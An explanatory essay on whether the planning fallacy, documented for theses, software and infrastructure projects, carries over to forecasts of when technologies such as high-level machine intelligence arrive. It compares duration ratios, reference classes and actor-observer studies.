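# Does the Planning Fallacy Carry Over to Forecasts of When Technologies Arrive?

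## Estimating a project and forecasting a technology

The planning fallacy is the tendency of people to expect their own project to go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mainly in people estimating their own work. Technology forecasts differ because the forecaster usually isn't building the technology. A forecaster might predict the year in which a fusion plant will first sell electricity, or a machine will first do some job as well as a person. People still apply the lesson about projects to such forecasts, including those about advanced AI.

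AI Impacts, a research group, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round. Respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If a similar survey in 2026 gave a median date of 2046, the practical question would be whether a reader who knows that projects run late should use 2056 instead.

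There are two arguments for the later date, and they are easily confused. The first is based on AI's own history. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, asked whether people should adjust their current views to correct for patterns in past AI predictions, and mentioned the common opinion that the field has repeatedly over-hyped itself. The second is based on theses, software and railway projects, which tend to overrun, often by a large fraction of the estimate. It rests on the assumption that a date for HLMI is the same sort of estimate, which needs examining.

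### The planning fallacy, the inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy". In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department that they published as a paper in 1979, they observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after missing many schedules. Engineers made the same mistake about repairs to power stations. They thought wishful thinking partly explained the error, but it is also common where underestimating carries a penalty.

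The planning fallacy is odd because the person holds two beliefs that do not fit together. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) gives the everyday example of an academic who carries home a full briefcase every Friday, intending to finish all of it, while knowing that they have never got past the first one or two jobs on any earlier weekend. The academic's general belief is pessimistic and correct, but their forecast for this weekend ignores it. Someone who guesses wrong without knowing how such weekends usually go has made an ordinary mistake, not committed the planning fallacy.

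Some later writers use the term more broadly. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, describes a planning fallacy "writ large" that includes underestimated costs and risks and overestimated benefits as well as late schedules. Only the part about time matters for arrival dates, so the narrow sense is the useful one here.

Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to the way people build the forecast. A planner thinks through the parts of the job at hand, which they called the internal approach. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) call it the inside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, and that is now the usual name. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if there are twenty independent ones, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.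 People don't do this sum intuitively. A planner who takes the outside view ignores the parts and looks at how long projects of this kind usually take.

Kahneman encountered both views in one afternoon. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making, and after about a year he had everyone write down how long the draft would still take. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman says the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. Minutes earlier, his own estimate had been in the same range as everyone else's. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the second forecast a fluke, which is fair, since one textbook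 proves nothing about projects in general. The episode is more telling about Fox, who knew the relevant history but did not connect it with his forecast until he was asked.

The earlier teams that Fox recalled are a reference class, the set of past cases on which an outside view rests. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The main difficulty is choosing the class. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated this with the sales of a new book, which could be compared with the author's other books, books on the same topic, or hardback novels in general. A narrow class contains similar cases but too few of them, and widening it adds cases that are less alike.

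Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find when precedents are scarce, as with unfamiliar technologies. In the report that introduced the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky gave the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukemia as an example of an "essentially unique" problem, one with little or no relevant past data. That is a forecast of a technology's arrival, and in their account the expert making it has only the details of the case to go on. A forecaster cannot neglect a record that does not exist, so if technology forecasts do err in a regular way, neglect of available history may not be the reason.

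They also suggested a partial solution. Development projects in different technologies may have costs that can't sensibly be compared, but the percentage by which each went over budget can be, because it depends on how realistic the planners were. Schedule overruns can be compared as percentages in the same way.

### Measuring lateness

The duration ratio is the actual time divided by the forecast time, both counted from the day of the forecast. If an engineer says in 2010 that a device is 10 years away and it first works in 2025, the ratio is 15/10 = 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the event came late, and a ratio below 1 means it came early. The overrun expresses the same information as a percentage of the estimate, here 50 percent. For Kahneman's textbook the ratio was about 4, excluding the year of work before the estimate.

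The 2056 date in the survey example also came from this. The original date, 2046, is 20 years from 2026, and multiplying 20 by 1.5 gives 30 years, or 2056. Anyone who makes that adjustment assumes a ratio of 1.5 for HLMI, and needs some reason to think that 1.5 is closer to the truth than 1 or 0.7.

We need to know what a forecast meant before we can treat lateness as evidence of bias. A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Surveys usually ask each respondent for such a date and report the median of the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that asked several groups when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50 percent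 chance of this happening in 2030 or earlier. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and 2037 among members of the public.

If such medians are unbiased, about half of them will prove late, because each gives the event an even chance of happening by that date. One late technology is therefore no evidence of a fallacy, but a long list of them would be. Among twenty unrelated technologies with unbiased medians, fifteen or more would arrive late only about 2 percent of the time. They must be unrelated because a single recession or cheap new chip can shift twenty technologies at once. A survey with thousands of respondents still provides only one case, because it concerns one event, which will come before or after the median date.

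Project estimates are often not medians. Suppose a job has a 40 percent chance of taking ten weeks, a 30 percent chance of taking fifteen and a 30 percent chance of taking twenty. An honest planner might estimate ten weeks because that is the most likely duration, but the job has a 60 percent chance of taking longer. The median is fifteen weeks. This difference may explain some of the lateness in project records, and it would not carry over to a survey that asks for the date by which a technology has a 50 percent chance of arriving. Many old technology forecasts, by contrast, give only a year, with no stated probability. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* assigns one "median AI" date to each of 95 AI predictions, so its data partly reflect the scorer's interpretation.

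### How the two tasks differ

Planners forecast their own work, but people who forecast a technology will usually do little or none of the work themselves, so they are observers. This difference could turn underestimates into overestimates. In the last of five studies by Buehler and colleagues, observers predicted when someone else would finish a task and overestimated the time. AI researchers who answer surveys don't fit neatly into either role, because they know the field from inside but each will contribute only a very small part of whatever leads to HLMI.

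Another difference is that a project such as a thesis or a kitchen renovation has a plan, whereas a technology forecast may rest on imagined steps, a trend line or a hunch. Three AI forecasters argued about this in Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023. Their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99 percent of the jobs that were then fully remote were 4 years (Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI), 13 years (Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy) and 40 years (Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch). Erdil objected that Kokotajlo had left very little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected even when one allows for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo answered that the law is basically the planning fallacy, and that it applies when a forecaster imagines a series of steps and adds them up, but not when a forecaster extrapolates a trend.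 For example, people who extrapolate the steady growth in the power of computer chips do not halve the slope because projects run late.

Kokotajlo corrected for the planning fallacy where he thought he had been imagining steps. He said he could easily picture the result in 2025, so he doubled the wait and arrived at 2027. For his forecast as a whole, he thought of the correction as about three extra years, while another participant thought almost any forecast should be lengthened by multiplying. But a flat multiplier ignores any delay a forecaster has already allowed for. Multiplying the wait by 1.5 for all three forecasters would add 2 years to Kokotajlo's median and 20 to Erdil's, although Erdil was the one who complained that the others had allowed too little for delay.

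The number of teams also matters. Kahneman's estimate concerned a textbook that only one team was writing, so the book would stall if the team did. A technology normally arrives as soon as anyone succeeds, so a delay at one laboratory need not delay its arrival.

Projects also tend to have a definite end, such as the recorded date on which a student submits a thesis. Some technology forecasts are nearly as exact, such as the one about eight-hour software tasks, but many are not. A commenter on the forum post *broad timelines* remarks that people have argued for years over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, already exists. Two honest scorers of an AGI forecast can therefore disagree about whether AGI arrived earlier than predicted or has not arrived yet.

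Much of the looseness comes from mixing up two events. Arrival is the first time anyone achieves a stated technical result. Deployment is the spread of a working technology into ordinary use, which can come years later. The question in Habryka's dialogue was about arrival, because it was when AI would be *able* to replace remote workers, not when employers would replace them. Cotra said she was surprised about deployment, because the AI products of 2023 were about what she had pictured for 2021. Deployment resembles a project more closely than arrival does, since getting a product to customers involves suppliers, budgets and a lot of fiddly work, and a forecaster can be too early about one and too late about the other.

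Finally, the technology may never arrive. Projects fail too, as Fox's 40 percent shows, but a team that makes a schedule has at least chosen something it believes it can do. Technology forecasts don't require that belief, and the technology may turn out to be impossible, or useless by the time it is possible. A forecast of a technology that never arrives has no duration ratio, so an average over the technologies that did arrive leaves it out.

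### What "transfer" could mean

The claim that the planning fallacy carries over to technology forecasts could mean three things. The error could have the same direction, so that technologies arrive after their median forecast dates clearly more than half the time. It could have the same size, with duration ratios close to those of projects. Or it could have the same causes, so that whatever misleads planners also misleads technology forecasters.

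None of these guarantees the others. Technology forecasts might be too early, as project estimates often are, but for a different reason, such as the publicity that a bold date attracts. Flyvbjerg argues that planners of very large projects often deliberately understate time and cost to win approval, which is deception and not a fallacy. Researchers answering a questionnaire don't have that motive, since they have no budget to get approved. AI researchers might also neglect obstacles just as planners do, and HLMI might still arrive before their median date because many teams were trying or because investment grew faster than expected.

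If only the direction of the planning fallacy carries over, a reader of the survey would have reason to expect a later date but wouldn't know how much later. If the size carries over too, the reader could multiply the forecast time by a number. The causes matter most for HLMI because it has no past arrivals to measure, so a ratio from bridges or batteries applies only if what made those forecasts late is also present in this one. What follows tests all three.

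## How late projects finish: personal tasks, software and construction

The best-known measurement of the planning fallacy comes from students finishing a thesis. In the first of their five studies, Buehler and colleagues phoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all in the last semester of an honors thesis course, and asked when they would hand the thesis in. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, a duration ratio of about 1.64. Only 11 of the 37, or 29.7 percent, finished within the time they had given as their most accurate prediction. Most students underestimated even though the thesis mattered to them and most of the work was already done.

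The true ratio was probably higher, because the averages leave out four students who still had not finished when the records stopped two semesters later. This gap in the data is called censoring, and it occurs when observation ends before an event has happened. If two semesters come to about 240 days, including those four students would raise the average actual time from 55.5 days to at least 75.

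The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These worst-case forecasts averaged 48.6 days, still a week too short, and fewer than half of the students met them. Asking for the worst case removed most of the average bias but did not make individual forecasts more accurate. The typical miss, whether early or late, was 23.2 days for the worst-case forecasts and 22.6 for the best guesses. The extra time improved the forecasts of students who ran late but worsened those of students whose best guesses were nearly right.

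Even so, the students' best guesses correlated strongly with the actual times. The correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean that a plot of actual against predicted times forms a rising straight line. It would have been 1 even if every student had taken exactly 1.6 times as long as predicted. Biased forecasts can therefore still put cases in the right order. Likewise, a list of dates for twenty technologies could be too early throughout and still be a good guide to which will come first.

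Other personal tasks give different ratios, partly because of how the question is worded. In *Time Predictions*, a book that draws on their systematic review of the research, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) describe a study in which people with twelve possible errands said how many they could run in two hours. The errands they picked would have taken about five hours, a ratio of 2.5. But in laboratory experiments with everyday tasks, people's time predictions are on average unbiased. Laboratory tasks are short and little goes wrong in them, whereas someone assembling a cupboard at home may find that the screws don't fit.

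### Software

Software developers usually estimate effort, meaning hours of work, rather than calendar time. A job of 100 hours can take three weeks or six months, depending on how many people do it and what else they have to do. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a field experiment in which companies estimated the effort for a real project. Companies told that the client wanted the work completed within three weeks gave lower estimates, although a rushed job needs a bigger team, more coordination and so more hours. A 20 percent overrun in effort delays the finish by 20 percent only if the same people keep working at the same rate. A manager who adds staff may still meet the date, and a team waiting for a client's approval can miss it without working any extra hours.

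Software developers estimate effort better than their reputation suggests. Across many kinds of work, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen put the average error at 20 to 30 percent, with no general tendency to guess too low or too high. They found no general bias in software either when they included the many small tasks, for which estimates were about right or too high. Among software projects of at least 100 work hours, the median overrun was about 20 percent.

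The bad reputation of project estimates comes largely from a few extreme cases. A task estimated at two hours can run six hours over, but it can't finish more than two hours early. Suppose a developer estimates ten weeks for each of five jobs, and they take 8, 9, 10, 12 and 21 weeks. Two finish early, one finishes on time and two finish late, so the median overrun is zero. The average overrun is 20 percent, all of it due to the last job. An average overrun is therefore weak evidence that forecasters lean toward early dates. The median overrun and the share of projects that ran late are better evidence, and also the right figures to compare with a survey that asks for median dates.

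Real cases can be more extreme than the 21-week job. A Norwegian public agency announced a budget of €25 million for a software project and received bids close to it. The project cost about €80 million before the agency cancelled it, though a restarted version eventually delivered.

Formal estimation methods seem to help mainly with extreme overruns. Jørgensen, in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, found that most software organizations rely on expert judgment rather than formal models. Of fifteen studies that compared the two, five found experts more accurate, five found models more accurate and five found no difference. One of them surveyed 597 Dutch companies, some of which used function points, a method that estimates the work from the functions a program must provide. Those companies were no more accurate than the others on small and medium projects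 and less accurate on large ones, but they had fewer overruns above 100 percent. Companies that use function points may differ from the others in other ways, so something else may explain why they had fewer of these overruns.

Jørgensen also points out that an expert's estimate can affect the work, while a model's estimate cannot if nobody saw it at the time. A programmer who has promised to finish in 40 hours may drop a feature to keep the promise. Project records therefore include some estimates that came true because people adjusted the work to fit them. Developers of a technology seldom do this for an outsider's forecast, so in this respect the records may understate how wrong such forecasts are.

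### Construction schedules

Famous construction projects give an exaggerated idea of normal lateness. According to Buehler and colleagues, the original 1957 estimates had the Sydney Opera House finished early in 1963. A scaled-down version opened in 1973, so the project took roughly 2.7 times as long as estimated. Their article also gives a less notorious example. British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a railway reach the west coast within ten years, and it took fourteen, or 1.4 times as long.

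The railway is more typical. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, compiled schedules for a public inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme. They measured each project's duration from the decision to build until it began to earn revenue, which fits the definition of the duration ratio well. Of the 249 hydroelectric dams with schedule data, eight in ten were late. The average overrun was 42 percent and the median was 27 percent. The worst took about five times as long as planned, and the quickest took 29 percent less time than planned.

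Other kinds of project range from on time to very late. Nuclear plants had an average schedule overrun of 65 percent, railways 48 percent, and plants burning coal, oil or gas 36 percent. Roads, bridges, tunnels and wind farms each averaged between 20 and 23 percent, and power transmission lines averaged 8 percent. Solar plants had no overrun on average, and only 22 percent were late. Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that large projects do best when they are quick and modular. Solar plants are modular because each consists of thousands of identical panels, while a nuclear plant is closer to a single enormous job.

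Overruns also vary by country. *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (2016) reports an average schedule overrun of 25 percent for 21 Chinese railways and zero for 74 Chinese roads. China kept to its schedules better than rich democracies did, although the study reports that problems with quality and safety were not uncommon. In Canada, a small sample of 21 transport projects overran by an average of 4 percent, compared with 42 percent elsewhere.

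Planners often allow for delay, but too little, as the students did with their worst-case dates. When Ontario's public power company approved a 10-kilometer tunnel at Niagara in 2004, it allowed 36 weeks of spare time in the tunneling contract, based on a risk analysis. In theory, that was enough to make on-time completion 90 percent certain. The tunnel entered service 42 months late.

Cost overruns get more attention than delays, and the two are easy to confuse. The dams that took 42 percent longer than planned cost 96 percent more than planned, so the often-repeated finding that dams cost about twice their budget does not mean that they take twice as long. Railways ran later than dams on average but went over budget by much less, 41 percent. Only half of the tunnels were late, but 73 percent went over budget. Delays do raise costs, because a late project goes on paying staff and interest.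 Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, reports that each year of delay added 4.64 percentage points to the cost overrun of transport projects. But spending more can also shorten a project, so a cost ratio is no substitute for a duration ratio.

### The dispute over baselines and samples

Critics of Flyvbjerg's figures object mainly to where he starts measuring overruns and which projects he includes. The dispute is almost entirely about cost, but it also affects the schedule figures, because Flyvbjerg's group measures both from the decision to build.

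Managers of the Great Belt and Øresund links, two large Danish sea crossings, complained that measuring overruns from this starting point meant they were blamed for changes that politicians had ordered later. They wanted to measure from a budget drawn up after those changes. Flyvbjerg replied in *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) that people can judge whether a decision was well informed only by the information available when it was made. In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui renewed the objection and argued for using the budget at contract signing, which usually makes the overrun smaller. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that a contract budget is the right baseline for judging contractors but not decision makers.

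That seems right, and it means neither figure is the single correct measure of the overrun. The size of the overrun depends heavily on which period is measured. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed 292 Swedish transport investments through successive national plans. Estimated costs rose by an average of 28 percent for projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next, but by only about 7 percent from the go-ahead to completion. During planning, the estimates for most projects changed little, while those for a minority rose sharply.

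People forecast technologies long before anyone signs a contract, so the early baseline is the closer comparison. If schedules follow the same pattern as Swedish costs, much of the lateness measured against early estimates comes from projects whose design had not settled. The comparison is limited, though, because construction projects can grow during planning. A railway that gains two stations is a bigger project, and it finishes late partly because of the added stations. The target of a technology forecast can grow in this way only if its definition of success is loose.

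The critics also objected that Flyvbjerg's original sample of 258 transport projects was too small and did not represent such projects in general. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that they had said in 2002 that the sample was unrepresentative. They had used every project with reliable data, and they argued that the missing ones were probably worse, since managers with embarrassing records have reason to withhold them. Their samples later grew to 2,062 projects, with similar results. They also noted that 55 of the 58 Australian projects in Love's sample had gone over budget, even when measured from the contract.

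This reply is strong on the direction of the error but weaker on its size, because a bigger sample gathered in the same way keeps whatever bias the smaller one had. Managers may hide bad projects, but scandals also attract auditors who publish the figures, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) continued to blame flawed methods for the findings. *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2019) responded that the critics had left 13 of 14 alleged statistical errors unanswered. The exchange did not settle how large a typical overrun is.

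Results from other samples vary widely. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that cost overruns were no more common than underruns. Eliasson cites average cost overruns of 8 percent for Norwegian roads and 135 percent for roads funded by American development aid. Someone taking an outside view of "road projects" could use either average in good faith.

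Projects are also selected by their forecasts, and better record-keeping would not remove this effect. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that selection can produce overruns even when the original forecasts had no bias. Suppose ten railway lines would each cost 100 million, and honest engineers estimate 80 million for five of them and 120 million for the other five. A ministry that funds the five with the lowest estimates will go 25 percent over budget on every one, although the ten estimates were right on average. The same thing happens with time when people start the jobs that look quick and put off the rest, because project records contain only the jobs that somebody started. This effect does not make a survey's median forecast too early, because the median is not the lowest answer.

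### Short tasks and long tasks

If lateness grows with the length of a project, a technology forecast to arrive in 20 years should arrive very late. Some evidence suggests that lateness does grow this way. People tend to underestimate the time needed for long tasks and overestimate it for short ones, or at least underestimate it less. Psychologists call this the magnitude effect.

Larger jobs appear to overrun more partly because of how researchers sort the data. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen imagine several equally experienced workers doing the same job, which is estimated to take 100 hours. By luck, some take longer and others finish sooner. If a researcher calls every job that took more than 100 hours "large", all the large jobs have overrun and all the small ones have finished early, even though the job was identical. In a comparison of 13 studies, all seven that measured size by actual time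 or cost found that people underestimated larger jobs more. The studies that measured size by the estimate found little or no underestimation of larger jobs.

Experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter fixes the size of the task, and they still show a smaller effect. People who estimated how long they would need to count a stack of paper were more optimistic about big stacks than small ones. In another experiment, people watched a circle on a screen and then held down a key for what felt like the same time. When the intervals ran from 494 to 847 milliseconds, they held the key too briefly for the longest one. A week later the intervals ran from 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, and they held the key too long for the 847-millisecond interval, which was now the shortest.

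Optimism can't explain that reversal. What can is regression toward the mean, here the habit of pulling an uncertain judgment toward the middle of the range. It is often a sensible habit, and a simple formula describes it:

estimate = typical time + *w* × (impression − typical time)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and should be low when the forecaster's impression of the job is unreliable. Suppose jobs typically take 10 hours, *w* is 0.6, and the forecaster's impression of each job happens to be accurate. A 30-hour job gets an estimate of 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 22 hours, so its duration ratio is 1.36. A 2-hour job gets an estimate of 5.2 hours and a ratio of 0.38. The long job finishes late and the short one early, even though the forecaster has no optimistic bias.

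If *w* correctly reflects how reliable the impressions are, jobs estimated at 22 hours will take 22 hours on average. Some will be 30-hour jobs that looked shorter, and others will be quick jobs that looked long. The lateness appears only when someone sorts the jobs by how long they took. A forecast's reader knows the estimate but not the outcome, so this form of the magnitude effect is no reason to add time.

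The middle of the range also depends on what the forecaster has just been thinking about. In one of Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's studies, software professionals who had just estimated a large task gave a median estimate of 195 hours for a medium-sized one, while those who had just estimated a small task gave 95 hours for the same medium-sized task.

It is therefore unsafe to extend the effect to forecasts of decades. Twenty years may be short for a technology. If a forecaster has in mind a range from 5 to 100 years, the pull toward the middle would push a 20-year forecast later, and the technology would tend to arrive before the forecast date. Nobody knows what range AI researchers have in mind when they answer a survey. The experiments also used tiny tasks, and a 20-year forecast is about a million times as long as a ten-minute task. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen say they do not know whether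 the effect contributes to the overruns of large projects.

In the project records, the ratio also doesn't rise steadily with project length. The theses, with about a month to go, had a higher ratio than dams that took seven or eight years, and Chinese roads that took almost four years were on time on average. The type of project seems to have mattered more than its length.

The ratios in the table are averages except where marked. The software figure is for hours of work, so it is only a rough substitute for a duration ratio. None of the ratios comes from forecasts spanning several decades. The ratio of 1.5 in the survey example is close to the one for railways, but there is no obvious reason to group HLMI with railways rather than with solar or nuclear plants.

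| Domain | Duration ratio | Share late | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honors theses | 1.64 | 70% | Buehler and colleagues |
| Software projects of 100 hours or more | about 1.2 (median, work hours) | not given | Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen |
| Solar plants | 1.00 | 22% | Flyvbjerg and Budzier |
| Roads | 1.20 | 71% | Flyvbjerg and Budzier |
| Tunnels | 1.22 | 50% | Flyvbjerg and Budzier |
| Wind farms | 1.22 | 64% | Flyvbjerg and Budzier |
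| Hydroelectric dams | 1.42 (median 1.27) | 80% | Flyvbjerg and Budzier |
| Railways | 1.48 | 80% | Flyvbjerg and Budzier |
| Nuclear plants | 1.65 | 93% | Flyvbjerg and Budzier |

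## Why planners underestimate, and which causes reach technology forecasters

A duration ratio from theses or railways applies to a technology only if the causes that misled those planners also mislead the technology's forecasters. Researchers have proposed several causes, each of which applies only under certain conditions. For example, people can neglect their own record only if they have one, and they have a reason to give too early a date only if they gain from it.

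### Imagining the plan and explaining away the past

Kahneman and Tversky thought that planners concentrate on the job at hand and neglect earlier ones. Buehler and colleagues tested this in their third study by recording 78 students as they predicted when they would finish a school project. Each student chose a project they meant to finish within two weeks and spoke every thought aloud while making the prediction. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were plans, such as going to their parents' house to type up a paper. Only 3 percent were about things that might go wrong, and 1 percent were about past problems. The students were on average 84 percent sure of finishing by the time they predicted, but only 44 percent did.

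People can also remember a missed date and decide that it doesn't count. The same students described and explained one occasion when they had finished late and one when a friend had. On seven-point scales, raters judged the students' reasons for their own lateness to be more temporary (4.7 against 3.8) and more specific to the one project (4.2 against 3.6) than their reasons for a friend's. An academic who blames last weekend's unfinished work on a visit from the in-laws will expect to finish this weekend if the in-laws are away, although something else may well come up. The students chose the occasions, however, so they may have picked ones that really were unusual.

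In the fourth study, an experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a second group reported how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments. A third group reported this too, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they behaved as usual, and wrote a story about how that could happen.

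| Group | Predicted | Actual | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted only | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% |
| Recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% |

Remembering the past made little difference by itself. Students typically reported finishing about a day before a deadline, but those in the second group still predicted they would finish this assignment about five days early. The bias disappeared only in the group that had to connect its record with the new assignment. Even that group's forecasts missed by an average of 1.9 days, about the same as the other groups', so the exercise made forecasts later without helping to identify which students would be late. It is also unclear whether the record itself helped, since any pessimistic story might have had the same effect and no group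 wrote one without first recalling the past.

The head of an AI laboratory meets the conditions for this error, having a plan, milestones and usually some missed dates to explain away. Researchers who answer a survey about HLMI have no plan for building it, but unless they extrapolate a trend, they may still imagine a series of steps and put a date on the last one.

Researchers can make excuses for their field's past delays, just as individuals can for their own. An AI researcher can blame the failure of old forecasts on slow computers and conclude that those failures have no bearing on current forecasts. That might be an excuse, but it might also be correct, because computers have become permanently faster. We can't determine which from the experiments.

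### Forecasting someone else's work

People seem to lose their optimism when the project is someone else's. For their fifth study, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 new students to predict when the students in the "predicted only" group would finish the tutorial. Three of these observers judged each of the 41 students, and all three saw the student's instructions, deadline and own predicted date. One also read the student's plans, another read the student's report of when they usually finished such work, and the third read both.

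The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, a duration ratio of about 1.24. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, a ratio of 0.80. The observers were no more accurate than the students. They missed by 2.7 days on average and the students by 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

Almost half of the observers (48 percent) mentioned the student's past when they listed their thoughts, compared with 2 percent of the students. Observers were also about four times as likely to mention possible problems. The student's past can't be the whole explanation, though, because observers who read only the student's plans still predicted 8.0 days. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the students were working out how to get the tutorial done, while the observers were deciding whether to believe someone else's predicted date.

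The observers' forecasts were too late partly because the students finished earlier than usual. The deadlines averaged about 10.5 days, and students said they typically finished 1.3 days before a deadline. Had they done so this time, they would have taken about 9.2 days, and the observers' forecast of 8.5 days would have been too early. Buehler and colleagues likewise point out that observers who rely on a person's record will underestimate whenever that person does worse than the record. The experiment is therefore good evidence that observers forecast later dates than the people doing the work, but weak evidence that observers' dates are too late.

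People doing a task aren't always more optimistic than observers. *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration* (Roy, Christenfeld and Jones, 2012) reviewed five earlier studies. In two of them, including the tutorial study, the people doing the task were more optimistic. The other three found no difference in bias, and in one of those, people who were going to work on a software project predicted it more accurately than people who were not.

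Roy and colleagues then ran their own test with 106 pairs of students. A coin toss decided who worked and who watched. Some workers counted out 250 sheets of paper, and others looked for spelling errors in a one-page story. Some pairs estimated the time beforehand and the rest afterwards. The error depended on the task, not on whether the person estimating had worked or watched. Both workers and watchers tended to underestimate the counting, which took a median of 6.8 minutes against a median estimate of 5. Both tended to overestimate the spelling check, which took 3.8 minutes against an estimate of 4.1.

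These results probably differ because participants predicted different things. In the two studies that found a gap, they predicted *when* they would finish a task, often with a deadline some way off. In most of the studies without a gap, they predicted how long the work itself would take. A student can leave an hour-long tutorial untouched for a week while doing other things, and an observer who knows students will expect that. Someone counting paper at a table doesn't face that kind of delay. Technology forecasters predict dates, so the tutorial study is the closer comparison.

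Expertise may make an observer less cautious. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which people estimated how long beginners would take to learn voicemail operations. Highly experienced observers were even more optimistic than the beginners, while people with moderate experience were more realistic, perhaps because they still remembered the difficulties. AI researchers are highly experienced observers of their own field, and they too may find the remaining steps easier to imagine than to carry out.

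### When crowds bet on other people's goals

A much larger study found observers erring in the opposite direction. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analyzed 6,150 markets on Manifold, a website where people trade on yes-or-no questions with play money. A market's price serves as the crowd's probability estimate. The person who opened each market had asked about their own future, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. Final prices averaged 49.4 percent, but only 45.0 percent of the outcomes happened, so the crowd was too optimistic by 4.4 percentage points. For markets on outside events, such as elections and technology releases, the same gap was 0.9 points.

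The error was larger when the outcome was uncertain. Chen and colleagues estimate that a personal goal priced at 50 percent came true 39 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for an outside event at the same price.

The error also appeared in markets where the people who set the goals never traded, so they did not cause it by overstating their own chances. Nearly all markets opened at the default price of 50 percent. During the first day, observers lowered the prices of outside events by an average of 4.5 points, toward the rate at which such events happen, but lowered the prices of personal goals by only 0.8 points. Trades by the people who set the goals later supplied 38 percent of the eventual movement toward the right answer, compared with 9 percent for people who opened markets on outside events.

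Chen and colleagues consider two explanations. Observers may share the person's hopes, or they may treat a stated goal as evidence because they know little else about the person. Markets on outcomes the person would not want, such as a relapse, were not overpriced, which fits the first explanation. But such outcomes are uncommon, so a trader who followed base rates would also have priced them low. The study also identified only 294 of these markets. Traders who had dealt with the person before did no better or worse than strangers. That result fits neither explanation neatly, since these traders should have either more sympathy or more information.

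The study conflicts with the tutorial experiment less than it seems to. In the experiment, observers predicted when students would finish a tutorial that nearly all of them were going to complete, because they needed it for course credit. On Manifold, traders predicted whether a person would do the task at all. The experimenters also gave each observer the student's own prediction and, in two of the three groups, a summary of the student's past behavior. A Manifold trader sees a question and a price, and has to look up the person's history.

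The errors also depend on what the people being judged went on to do. Observers could have been equally skeptical in both settings and still have been too pessimistic about the tutorial students, who finished earlier than usual, and too optimistic about the Manifold users, who fell short of their goals more often than the prices implied. But these outcomes can't explain why traders marked down outside events so much more than personal goals, so sympathy or lack of information probably plays some part.

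In both settings, observers were less optimistic than the person concerned. On the first day of trading, people with goals pushed up the prices for their own goals by 2.9 points on average, while other human traders pushed those prices down slightly. Trades are only a rough guide to beliefs, but the direction matches the tutorial experiment.

How accurately an outsider forecasts a technology's arrival depends largely on the starting point. A forecaster who starts with how often similar events happen by a given date is like a trader on outside events, where prices were nearly right. Starting from a laboratory's announced target makes the forecaster more like a trader on a personal goal. The tutorial observers' predictions also followed the students' own dates to some extent, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.65.

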